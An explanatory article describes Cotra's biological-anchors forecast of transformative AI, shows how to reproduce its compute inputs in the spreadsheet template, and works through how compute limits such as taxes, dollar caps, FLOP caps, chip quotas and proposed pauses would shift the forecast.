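# Using the spending and hardware assumptions of the biological-anchors forecast to estimate the effect of limits on compute

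## What the biological-anchors forecast is and why its compute inputs can represent a policy

The biological-anchors forecast is a quantitative model of when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become affordable. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, set it out in a long draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra quantified this as growth ten times as fast as today's, so that the economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five. The definition doesn't specify what kind of software would cause this, so Cotra made the question calculable by narrowing it to a single trained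 AI model that would bring about the change if it were copied and used everywhere.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a good case that TAI might arrive within ten to twenty years, because the answer affected how much money to put into AI risk and how specific its plans could be. In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others had used biology to forecast AI progress. They estimated when a computer as powerful as the human brain would be cheap, and they tended to expect human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected, in conversation with Filan, that having such a computer is the smaller part of the problem, because someone still has to find the program that makes it intelligent. The 2020 report is mainly an attempt to estimate how much compute that search would take. Cotra released it as a draft and warned, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular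 estimates were "very much in flux".

### Training runs and FLOP

In current AI, the search for a program consists of training a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the network attempts a task, the training software scores the result and adjusts the parameters a little, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, describes training as a brute-force alternative to writing explicit instructions. Nobody has to know how to spell out the task, but making so many attempts requires a great deal of processing power, which costs money.

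Researchers measure this computation by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure computing speed in FLOP per second. Because the totals are so large, people compare them by order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is three OOM more than 10²³. Growth rates in OOM per year can be added together. If spending grows by 0.2 OOM a year and the FLOP that a dollar buys grows by 0.1 OOM a year, the compute a developer can buy grows by 0.3 OOM a year.

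For scale, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The run used about 10²³ FLOP and, by Cotra's estimate, cost about $1 million. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Six hypotheses about the compute required

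No existing system directly shows how much computation it would take to train TAI. Cotra used the human brain as the one working example of general intelligence and asked how much computation went into making it. The answer depends on what counts as making a brain, so the report has six hypotheses, each with its own probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. All six rely, directly or indirectly, on an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

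Two of the hypotheses add up biological computation. The lifetime hypothesis counts the computation one brain performs from birth to about age 32, which is 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds. Cotra moved the centre of this distribution up by about three orders of magnitude, partly because neural networks already need far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. The evolution hypothesis counts the computation performed by every nervous system from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra roughly estimates 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution and an average of 10²⁵ FLOP per second across all the animals alive at the time, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

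The three neural-network hypotheses carry most of the weight, and they start from the size of the network. Cotra assumed one that runs on about ten times the computation of a brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time in which the network processes as much as a person does in one second. It would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training cost then follows from a formula:

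training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The expression in brackets is a scaling law, fitted to earlier networks, for the number of data points a network with P parameters needs; α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model gets feedback on every word, whereas a StarCraft player may have to finish a ten-minute game to learn whether it won. Each such stretch counts as one data point, so training with a horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as much compute.

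Cotra applies the formula to a network that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumes that this takes an hour of play (H = 3,600) and a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with F = 10¹¹ and 3 billion parameters. With K at 1,700, the scaling law gives about 65 billion data points. Multiplying this by H and F gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost about $200 million, which in Cotra's view explained why nobody had done it.

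The horizon for TAI was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Routine work such as customer service seemed learnable over short horizons, but the ability to learn new skills efficiently might not be, since natural selection presumably shaped it over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra therefore split the range into three: short (one second to about 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years).

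The genome hypothesis uses the same formula with a horizon of one to 32 years, but sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same.

| Hypothesis | What fixes the compute required | Median FLOP | Weight |
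|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
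| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the hypothesis describes the least compute that would suffice. A widely read summary by Epoch AI swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights. Before combining the distributions, Cotra trimmed their lower ends, arguing that if a training run of AlphaStar's size could produce TAI, some company would already have done it. The trimming reduces the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to practically zero and tapers off by 10²⁷ FLOP. It removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ FLOP in the table.

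The requirements distribution is a weighted sum of the six hypotheses' distributions, and it gives a single probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra told Filan that it spans about 22 OOM. Cotra also called the weighting the most subjective part of the exercise and said it drew nearly all the criticism. Weighting the hypotheses equally changes the median date little, but it considerably changes the probabilities for the next five or ten years.

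### From required compute to a yearly probability

Besides required compute, the forecast has three quantities that change from year to year: algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, due to better methods. Hardware prices are expressed as FLOP per dollar, and the model measures their improvement by the price halving time, the number of years it takes the price of a FLOP to halve. Spending is the dollar cost of the largest single training run. It follows a spending path, defined by a starting cost and a doubling time, until it reaches the GDP ceiling, the maximum share of the largest national economy that one run can cost (1% by default).

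Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives affordable compute. Multiplying again by the gain from algorithmic progress gives effective compute, the amount of 2020-style computation that the purchase is worth. Later work at Open Philanthropy on the speed of AI development uses the same accounting, in which a doubling in the quality of software doubles the effective compute from each FLOP. For any year t the forecast is then

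probability(t) = sum over the hypotheses of weight × F(effective compute in year t)

where F, for each hypothesis, is now the probability that this much compute or less is enough. Algorithmic progress can differ between hypotheses, so effective compute can too. The calculation amounts to finding how far along the requirements distribution the best-funded developer has got by year t, and reading off the share of probability that lies behind. Because Cotra assumed that TAI will not arrive this century if all six hypotheses are too low, the total cannot pass 90% before 2100, however much compute anyone buys.

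The result is a probability that the required compute is affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for the probability that TAI exists. TAI could come later than the compute, because training also needs data and suitable environments, which may not be ready. It could come earlier if a collection of specialised systems, or some hand-written programming, did the same work before any single model could. Filan pointed out that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP or more might take a very long time even on a vast computer. Cotra replied that developers can do much of the work in parallel, but was least sure that this would be enough for the evolution hypothesis and the longest horizons.

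### The headline forecasts

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability is about 46% by 2050. Epoch AI's summary gives 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying more precision than the method has. Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to about 2040 and raised the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Much of the change came from a lower threshold for TAI. Cotra had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation, and that short-horizon training might be enough to automate that research.

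These dates are now of historical interest. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits the report with anticipating the AI boom and getting right most of the assumptions its critics attacked, but he no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. He places most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Newer forecasts also estimate the required compute differently. The AI Futures Model, revised in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), derives it from measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete, rather than from comparisons with the brain.

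### A limit on compute as a change of inputs

The older model remains useful for questions about policy because it separates what TAI requires from how much compute a developer can buy. A legal cap on training runs, a tax on them or a restriction on the supply of chips would each leave developers with fewer FLOP, and the calculation depends only on the amount of compute available to them, whatever the reason for it. An analyst can therefore run the model once with unrestricted inputs (the baseline run), then slow the spending path, lower the GDP ceiling or lengthen the price halving time and run it again with the same requirements distribution (the restricted run). The gap between the two results, in percentage points at a given date or in years at a given probability, is a first estimate of the policy's effect.

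The baseline forecast does not already include a policy, which helps when estimating the effect of one. Epoch AI lists outside events that might hamper development among the report's omissions, and Cotra acknowledged that unforeseen bottlenecks, including regulation, make the near-term probabilities too high. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets a precedent for changing the model's inputs. It replaces Cotra's original figures for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency with predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The requirements distribution stays fixed, and the output changes substantially. The paper makes this substitution to compare forecasters, but a policy estimate needs the same kind of substitution.

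Spending and FLOP per dollar affect the forecast only through their product, so in any one year a tenfold cut in spending has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the price of computation. Either removes one order of magnitude (OOM) of compute. The requirements distribution spreads 90 percentage points of probability over about 22 OOM, so losing one OOM lowers the probability that developers have enough compute by roughly four points on average, and by more in the middle of the distribution, where the hypotheses overlap. Because the effect depends on how far along the distribution developers are when the policy removes the compute, the baseline matters even to someone with no interest in its dates.

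## Reproducing the unrestricted forecast

To estimate the effect of a policy, an analyst first needs a baseline run that comes out where Cotra's did. Cotra wrote the full model in Python, but the report also links to a template spreadsheet covering 2025 to 2100, and it is much easier to change a cell there than to change the code. Seven of its inputs determine affordable compute:

| Input | Template value | OOM per year |
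|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ | |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | |
| Doubling time of that cost, at the start | 2 years | 0.15 |
| GDP ceiling | 1% | |
| GDP growth | 3% a year | 0.013 |

All amounts are in 2020 dollars. The right-hand column converts the growth rates to orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Something that doubles or halves every d years changes by 0.301/d OOM a year, because log₁₀(2) is 0.301. A percentage growth rate r converts to log₁₀(1 + r), so 3% becomes 0.013. Spending and hardware together add 0.27 OOM a year to affordable compute, a factor of about 1.9. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as GDP, and the total falls to 0.13 OOM a year, a factor of about 1.4.

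The starting price is based on the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor that cost about $1 an hour to rent. Cotra assumed that training would use about a third of its peak speed, and arrived at roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. The price then halves twice by 2025, which gives the template's 4 × 10¹⁷. The maximum of 10²⁴ is 6.4 OOM higher. At 0.12 OOM a year, hardware reaches it in 2078, so this limit doesn't affect forecasts for the first half of the century. The GDP ceiling is based on the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

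The other cells in the template hold placeholders, which will not reproduce Cotra's forecast. They weight the six hypotheses equally, at about 17% each, and assign zero probability to all six being too low. They also cap the gain from algorithmic progress at 0 OOM, so the two-year halving time in a nearby cell has no effect. The best-guess run needs Cotra's own weights and a rate of algorithmic progress for each hypothesis. Cotra's halving times for the compute required range from 2 to 3.5 years, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the model's hardware side, gives the maximum gains as one to five OOM.

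### Affordable compute from 2025 to 2050

Three formulas turn the inputs into affordable compute, with "min" meaning the smaller of two quantities:

spending(t) = min( $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2), 1% × GDP(t) )

FLOP per dollar(t) = min( 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((t − 2025)/2.5), 10²⁴ )

affordable compute(t) = spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t)

US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so at 3% growth the ceiling is about $240 billion in 2025 and $510 billion in 2050.

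Spending doubles every two years, so in the fifteen years to 2040 it doubles 7.5 times, from $1 billion to $181 billion. This is below that year's ceiling of about $380 billion. Over the same period the price of computation halves six times, giving 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. The spending in 2040 therefore buys 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute (FLOP) | With Cotra's 2022 price |
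|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 4.4 × 10³¹ |
| 2050 | $510 billion (at the ceiling) | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10³² | 2.0 × 10³³ |

The unrestricted forecast already includes a ceiling on spending, so a policy that lowers the ceiling tightens an existing limit. Spending reaches the ceiling in 2042. Without it, the largest training run of 2050 would cost $5.8 trillion, so the ceiling lowers the baseline for that year by about one order of magnitude.

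The last column uses a correction that Cotra made in 2022. The original price of compute was too high for three reasons. The A100, a chip that came out just after the report, did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Multiplying 2.5 for each of the first two factors by 1.5 for the third gives about 9.4, and Cotra's figure for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra left the price's halving time at 2.5 years, so the correction adds just under one OOM in every year.

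### Whether spending doubles every two years or every two and a half

The template has a spending doubling time of 2 years, while *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's figure as 2.5 years. Cotra based her spending path on two points, $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and concluded that spending would double about every two years. The exact doubling time between those points is 2.26 years. But she also reviewed the comparison with the tournament forecasts before publication and agreed that 2.5 years was a reasonable doubling time for the whole period from 2025.

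*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a commentary on that comparison, offers a tentative reconstruction in which spending doubles every two years until 2040, slows as it nears 1% of GDP, and then grows in step with the economy. The arithmetic supports this, since spending that starts with a two-year doubling time and then slows near the 1% ceiling has averaged one doubling every 2.5 years by 2047. So does the template's label, which describes the cell as the doubling time at the start of the period.

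The full model does approach the ceiling gradually. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra modelled spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress as logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and level off near a maximum. A simple way to get a similar bend is

spending = 1 / (1/unlimited spending + 1/ceiling)

The smooth curve gives about $122 billion in 2040, which is closer to Cotra's $100 billion than the $181 billion from a sharp corner. The difference is largest in 2042, when the two paths would otherwise cross and the smooth curve is at half the ceiling, 0.3 OOM lower. By 2050 the difference is 0.04 OOM.

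The sensible baseline is therefore a starting doubling time of 2 years with a ceiling. Using 2.5 years throughout and also slowing growth near the ceiling would count the slowdown twice. A constant 2.5 years with a sharp ceiling is a fair alternative. It lowers affordable compute by 0.45 OOM in 2040 but makes no difference in 2050, because both paths have reached the ceiling by then.

### From affordable compute to a probability

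Algorithmic progress enters separately for each hypothesis. If a is the halving time of the compute required under a hypothesis and m is the maximum gain in OOM, then

effective compute(t) = affordable compute(t) × min( 2^((t − 2025)/a), 10^m )

The spreadsheet instead leaves compute unchanged and shifts each hypothesis's distribution down by the same factor, which is equivalent. The results then go into the weighted sum from the previous section.

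The spreadsheet holds the six distributions in a separate tab. For rough work it is enough to replace each one with a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on Cotra's median, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM. A halving time of three years for every hypothesis is a workable average. It amounts to 0.1 OOM a year, which matches a reader's comment under Cotra's draft that the requirements fall by about one OOM a decade. The maximum gains below are those in the tournament team's copy of the spreadsheet. For 2050, when affordable compute is 10³²·³ FLOP, the sum looks like this:

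| Hypothesis | Weight | Maximum gain (OOM) | Effective compute | Median requirement | Share of distribution covered | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2 | 10³⁴·³ | 10²⁸ | 98% | 4.9 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 2 | 10³⁴·³ | 10³¹ | 87% | 17.3 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 | 10³⁴·⁸ | 10³³·⁵ | 67% | 6.7 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 | 10³⁴·⁸ | 10³⁴·⁵ | 55% | 16.4 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 4 | 10³⁴·⁸ | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2.2 |
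| Evolution | 10% | 5 | 10³⁴·⁸ | 10⁴¹ | 2% | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 48%. More than two-thirds of that comes from the short-horizon and medium-horizon hypotheses. A small change in compute affects the medium-horizon contribution most, because developers are passing the middle of that distribution in 2050. Removing one order of magnitude of compute in 2050 lowers the total by about eight percentage points. The same reduction in 2030, when developers have only reached the lower tails of most distributions, lowers it by about three.

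The standard deviation of 3 OOM was picked to match Cotra's published results, so agreement with them proves little. A better check is to put in the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and change nothing else. They expected a $35 million training run in 2024, with the cost doubling every 8.4 years and the price of compute halving every 4.1 years.

| Inputs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
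|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess, published result | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's best guess, simplified model | 8% | 48% | 80% |
| Superforecasters' medians, published result | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters' medians, simplified model | 4% | 18% | 64% |

The simplified model stays within four percentage points of the spreadsheet even with the superforecasters' inputs, which remove about four orders of magnitude of affordable compute by 2050. It reaches 50% during 2051, compared with 2052 in Cotra's model. It can show roughly how much a restriction matters, but it can't settle differences of two or three points. It also doesn't trim the lower ends of the distributions as Cotra does, so it gives too much probability to training runs below about 10²⁷ FLOP. With the template's placeholder weights and no algorithmic progress, it gives 37% for 2050, so an analyst who changes only the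 template's compute inputs can go far wrong.

The spreadsheet lets the chance that all six hypotheses are too low change over time. The tournament team's copy lowers it from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, while the calculations here hold it at 10%, a difference that matters late in the century.

### Best-guess, conservative and aggressive runs

Cotra also made conservative and aggressive forecasts, with medians of about 2090 and 2040. They don't directly estimate the effect of restricting compute. The conservative forecast starts from a $300 million training run in 2025 instead of a $1 billion one. This lowers spending by only 0.5 OOM, and the gap closes once both spending paths reach the ceiling. A change that small can't account for a median almost forty years later than the main forecast's, so most of the delay must come from other inputs.

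*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses "most conservative" and "most aggressive" differently. Its runs with these names combine the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentile forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms, and give probabilities of 7% and 32% by 2050, both below Cotra's best guess. Both runs use Cotra's requirements distribution, so they come closer to what a policy estimate needs, although they describe what forecasters expected to happen without any policy.

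Cotra's 2022 revisions include a lower starting price for compute, which raises the simplified model's probability of TAI by 2050 from 48% to 55% and moves the 50% date from 2051 to 2047. The median that Cotra announced that year was 2040, seven years earlier, largely because of a lower threshold for TAI. Cotra also became a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. An analyst should use 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to reproduce the 2020 baseline, or 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for a more accurate starting price. The baseline and restricted runs must use the same figure, or the price correction will show up as an effect of the policy.

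### Turning lost compute into years of delay

Policymakers often want to know how many years a restriction would buy. Suppose that it removes R OOM of effective compute in every year, and that effective compute still grows by g OOM a year. A developer who would have reached some level in year T is now R short of it, and makes up the difference at g a year. Therefore

delay in years = R / g

In the baseline, g depends on the period:

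| Period | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Total growth (OOM a year) | Delay per OOM removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 2.7 years |
| After 2042, with algorithms still improving | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 4.3 years |
| After algorithmic gains run out | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 | 7.5 years |
| After 2078, when hardware also stops improving | 0.013 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 78 years |

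The same tenfold cut therefore causes a longer delay the later it comes, because everything else is growing more slowly. The length of the delay also depends heavily on whether the model's growth rates are right. Algorithmic progress, for example, may be much faster than the model assumes. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, based on historical data, that the compute required halves every 0.75 years, which is 0.40 OOM a year instead of 0.10. At that rate, total growth before 2042 would be 0.67 OOM a year, and losing one OOM would delay developers by 1.5 years instead of 2.7.

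The rule assumes that g stays constant throughout the delay. For example, if a rise in chip prices removes two OOM, and developers would otherwise have reached a given level of compute in early 2038, dividing by 0.37 gives a delay of 5.4 years. But spending reaches its ceiling in 2042, partway through the delay. Developers recover about 1.6 OOM before then and the remaining 0.4 at the slower rate, so the actual delay is 6 years. When g changes during the delay, the analyst has to calculate the time spent at each growth rate and add the results.

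R may not be constant either. If a policy cuts the starting cost of the largest run from $1 billion to $100 million without changing the doubling time, it removes one OOM until 2042. Baseline spending then reaches the ceiling, while restricted spending keeps doubling until it catches up in 2049, so the policy doesn't change the forecast for 2050.

A policy that slows a growth rate has the opposite effect, since the loss increases every year. The rule still works if R is the gap at the baseline date and g is the growth rate under the restriction. For example, lengthening the price halving time from 2.5 to 5 years reduces growth by 0.06 OOM a year. By 2035 the gap is 0.6 OOM, restricted growth is 0.31 OOM a year, and developers reach the baseline's 2035 level 1.9 years late. Dividing the gap by the baseline growth rate of 0.37 would give only 1.6 years.

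A fixed legal limit on the FLOP in a training run is a more extreme case. Training compute stops growing at the limit, so g then comes only from algorithmic progress. Once that progress reaches the maximum gain assumed under a hypothesis, g is zero, and developers cannot reach a higher level of effective compute while the limit lasts.

Even when R is constant, the delay differs slightly between hypotheses because their algorithmic gains end at different times. With a three-year halving time, the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses reach their maximum gain of two OOM in 2045, while the evolution hypothesis keeps gaining until about 2075. If a policy keeps compute one OOM below its unrestricted level in every year, the simplified model reaches its original 2050 probability 4.7 years late, compared with the 4.3 years the rule gives for the medium-horizon hypothesis alone.

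## Matching a policy to the input that represents it

Cotra's 2020 report did not model policy. In a 2022 comment addressed to Cotra, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett quoted the report's statement that it did not attempt to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Barnett wrote that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, forecasts that assumed no regulation would have left out one of the most important factors.

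Nobody appears to have published a run of the model that simulates a policy. The closest substitutes are forecasts that people changed for other reasons. For example, a policy that removed as much compute as the superforecasters' inputs do would lower the probability for 2050 by roughly the same amount as those inputs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the delay from slower growth in compute, but with a different model from Cotra's. It forecasts the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length, because its model makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute available for experiments. In Cotra's model, the same change would slow the growth of effective compute by only a little over a third, from 0.37 to 0.24 OOM a year, because algorithms would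 keep improving at the same rate as before.

### What each kind of policy changes

To model a policy, an analyst chooses an input, decides what kind of change the policy makes to it, and sets the dates. A change of level keeps the input the same number of orders of magnitude below its unrestricted path every year. A slower growth rate widens that gap each year. A ceiling has no effect until the unrestricted path reaches it, after which the gap widens as fast as the unrestricted path grows.

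| Policy | Input to change | Kind of change | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar limit on training budgets | Spending | Ceiling | Starts when unrestricted spending reaches the limit; ends on repeal |
| Tax or licence fee on compute | FLOP per dollar | Level | Starts with the charge; ends on repeal |
| Quota on chip production | Spending | Growth rate | Starts gradually, because existing chips stay in use; ends gradually, as factories expand |
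| Moratorium on new data centres | Spending | Ceiling | Starts when sites under construction are full; ends gradually, as builders catch up |
| Export controls | FLOP per dollar in the target country | Level | Starts when stockpiles run out; weakens as the country finds substitutes |
| Halt to chip development | Price halving time | Growth rate, which falls to zero | Starts once the last finished designs are on sale; ends when new designs arrive |
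| FLOP limit on training runs | Spending and FLOP per dollar together | Ceiling | Starts when unrestricted compute reaches the limit; ends on repeal |

A tax is the easiest policy to enter into the model. A 100% tax doubles the price of compute, which reduces the compute each dollar buys by 0.3 OOM. The analyst should halve the FLOP per dollar rather than the starting cost of the largest run, because the starting cost no longer affects the forecast by 2050, while the tax would still apply. Effective compute in the baseline doubles about every ten months before 2042, so a tax that halves it during that period causes a delay of about ten months.

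In an online exchange about taxing GPUs, the graphics processors that developers use for training, one participant similarly expected a worldwide 100% surcharge to make a difference of only months. Another comment gave a greater than 10% chance of much harsher controls that would cut the largest developers' effective compute by more than 99%. A 99% cut is two orders of magnitude, or about five and a half years of delay at the same growth rate. To achieve this with a tax alone, a government would have to make compute a hundred times as expensive.

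A quota on chips takes longer to have its full effect because it limits how many chips are made each year, while a training run can use chips made over several years. If chips last five years and the quota stops annual output from growing, the stock of working chips keeps growing for another five years, until all of them were made under the quota. A shortage would also raise the price of chips. An analyst can represent the shortage as either lower spending or a higher price, but entering both would count the same missing chips twice.

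A moratorium on new data centres still lets owners put better chips into existing ones, so the analyst can hold spending constant and let the price of compute keep falling. Export controls raise the cost of compute in one country by an amount that depends on how well its own chips perform. They change the forecast only if that country would otherwise have had the largest training run.

### Dollar caps and FLOP caps

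A cap on dollars still lets compute grow, because the same money buys more FLOP every year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) says training performance per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which matches the model's price halving time of 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar cap allows ten times as much compute after about eight years.

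A cap on FLOP limits the product of two inputs, spending and FLOP per dollar, so no single input represents it. As hardware gets cheaper, the cap allows the same amount of compute, but a training run at the limit costs less.

The two caps can start out identical and still end far apart. Suppose that both begin in 2030 at the level of the largest unrestricted run, which costs $5.7 billion and uses 9.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The simplified model from the previous section then gives these results:

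| Year | Compute allowed by the dollar cap (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the FLOP cap | Probability, unrestricted | Probability, dollar cap | Probability, FLOP cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | $5.7 billion | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2040 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | $350 million | 28% | 18% | 12% |
| 2050 | 2.3 × 10³⁰ | $22 million | 48% | 32% | 15% |

By 2050 the dollar cap has removed 2.0 orders of magnitude of compute, and the FLOP cap has removed 4.4. Under the FLOP cap, the probability still rises from 8% to 15%, entirely because of algorithmic progress.

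To enter a FLOP cap, the analyst has to freeze both spending and FLOP per dollar from the year in which the cap takes effect. If only spending stops growing, the result is a dollar cap. If only the price stops falling, spending alone raises compute by another two OOM by 2050. The simplest method is to add one formula:

restricted compute(t) = min( affordable compute(t), cap )

The template's two limits can have the same effect without a new formula. For the example above, the analyst sets the maximum FLOP per dollar to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and the GDP ceiling to 0.027%, which equals $5.7 billion when GDP is $21 trillion. GDP growth must also be set to zero, or the ceiling will rise by 3% a year.

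Freezing the price of compute gives the right total FLOP, but hardware would keep improving under a FLOP cap. Anyone who also wants to report a run's cost should let the price fall and divide the cap by each year's FLOP per dollar, as in the table.

Peter Barnett distinguishes FLOP caps from hardware caps, which limit how many operations per second a developer's chips can perform. A hardware cap might be 5,000 trillion FLOP per second, for example, or about five of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at top speed. A developer who trains for twice as long can use twice as many FLOP, so an analyst can convert a hardware cap to a FLOP cap only by assuming a maximum length for a training run.

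### Proposals that limit compute

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a proposal addressed to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, recommends a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Above this "moratorium threshold", only a new international consortium could train AI systems. Above a lower "danger threshold", companies would first have to give a regulator evidence that their systems were safe. One major country would start with a national cap and then draft a treaty for others to sign.

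At the template's 2025 price, 10²⁴ FLOP costs $2.5 million. If the cap applied to everyone from 2025, the simplified model would give a probability of about 2% by 2050. Even this is probably too high, because most of it comes from the low end of the distributions, which Cotra trimmed. The effect of the cap is harder to judge, because the baseline may start too high. The model's unrestricted run in 2025 is 400 times as large as the cap, whereas Peter Barnett puts frontier training runs that year at 10 to 100 times the cap. If the baseline does start too high, part of the difference between the capped and unrestricted runs comes from that error rather than from the policy.

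Miotti also wants the consortium to revise the threshold as algorithms improve. If the cap fell as fast as the compute required, effective compute would stay constant and the probability would stop rising. If the compute required halved every three years, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in five years. Peter Barnett cites a much faster estimate, in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cap would have to fall to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP over the same five years.

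The exemption for the consortium matters even more. The forecast depends on the largest training run anywhere, which the consortium would be free to carry out under this plan. A restricted run of the forecast should therefore use the consortium's expected budget. Using 10²⁴ FLOP instead would estimate when a private company could afford to train TAI, rather than when anyone could.

The US proposals of 2026 rely less on fixed FLOP limits. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios for advanced AI, offers the government four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. Two of them limit how companies use compute. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. In the model, affordable compute stays frozen for as long as the pause lasts.

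The other compute option sets minimum shares, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish. This leaves 5% for improving AI capabilities, and AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research adds as much progress as another 5% would. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of agreements to pause AI, Gan (2026) assumes that an unrestricted developer puts half its compute into capability research. A fall from 50% to the combined 10% removes 0.7 OOM, and a fall to 5% removes 1 OOM. Either is a change of level, which the analyst can enter by lowering FLOP per dollar. The estimate assumes that the largest training run shrinks in proportion, but a company could protect that run by cutting smaller experiments.

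### Proposals that limit capability or release

The remaining two options from AI Futures Project don't directly limit compute. One would let companies use AI in AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The other would set a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors check it. Cotra's model has no input for either. The nine-month rule might slow algorithmic progress, while the effect of a risk limit would depend on what the assessors found.

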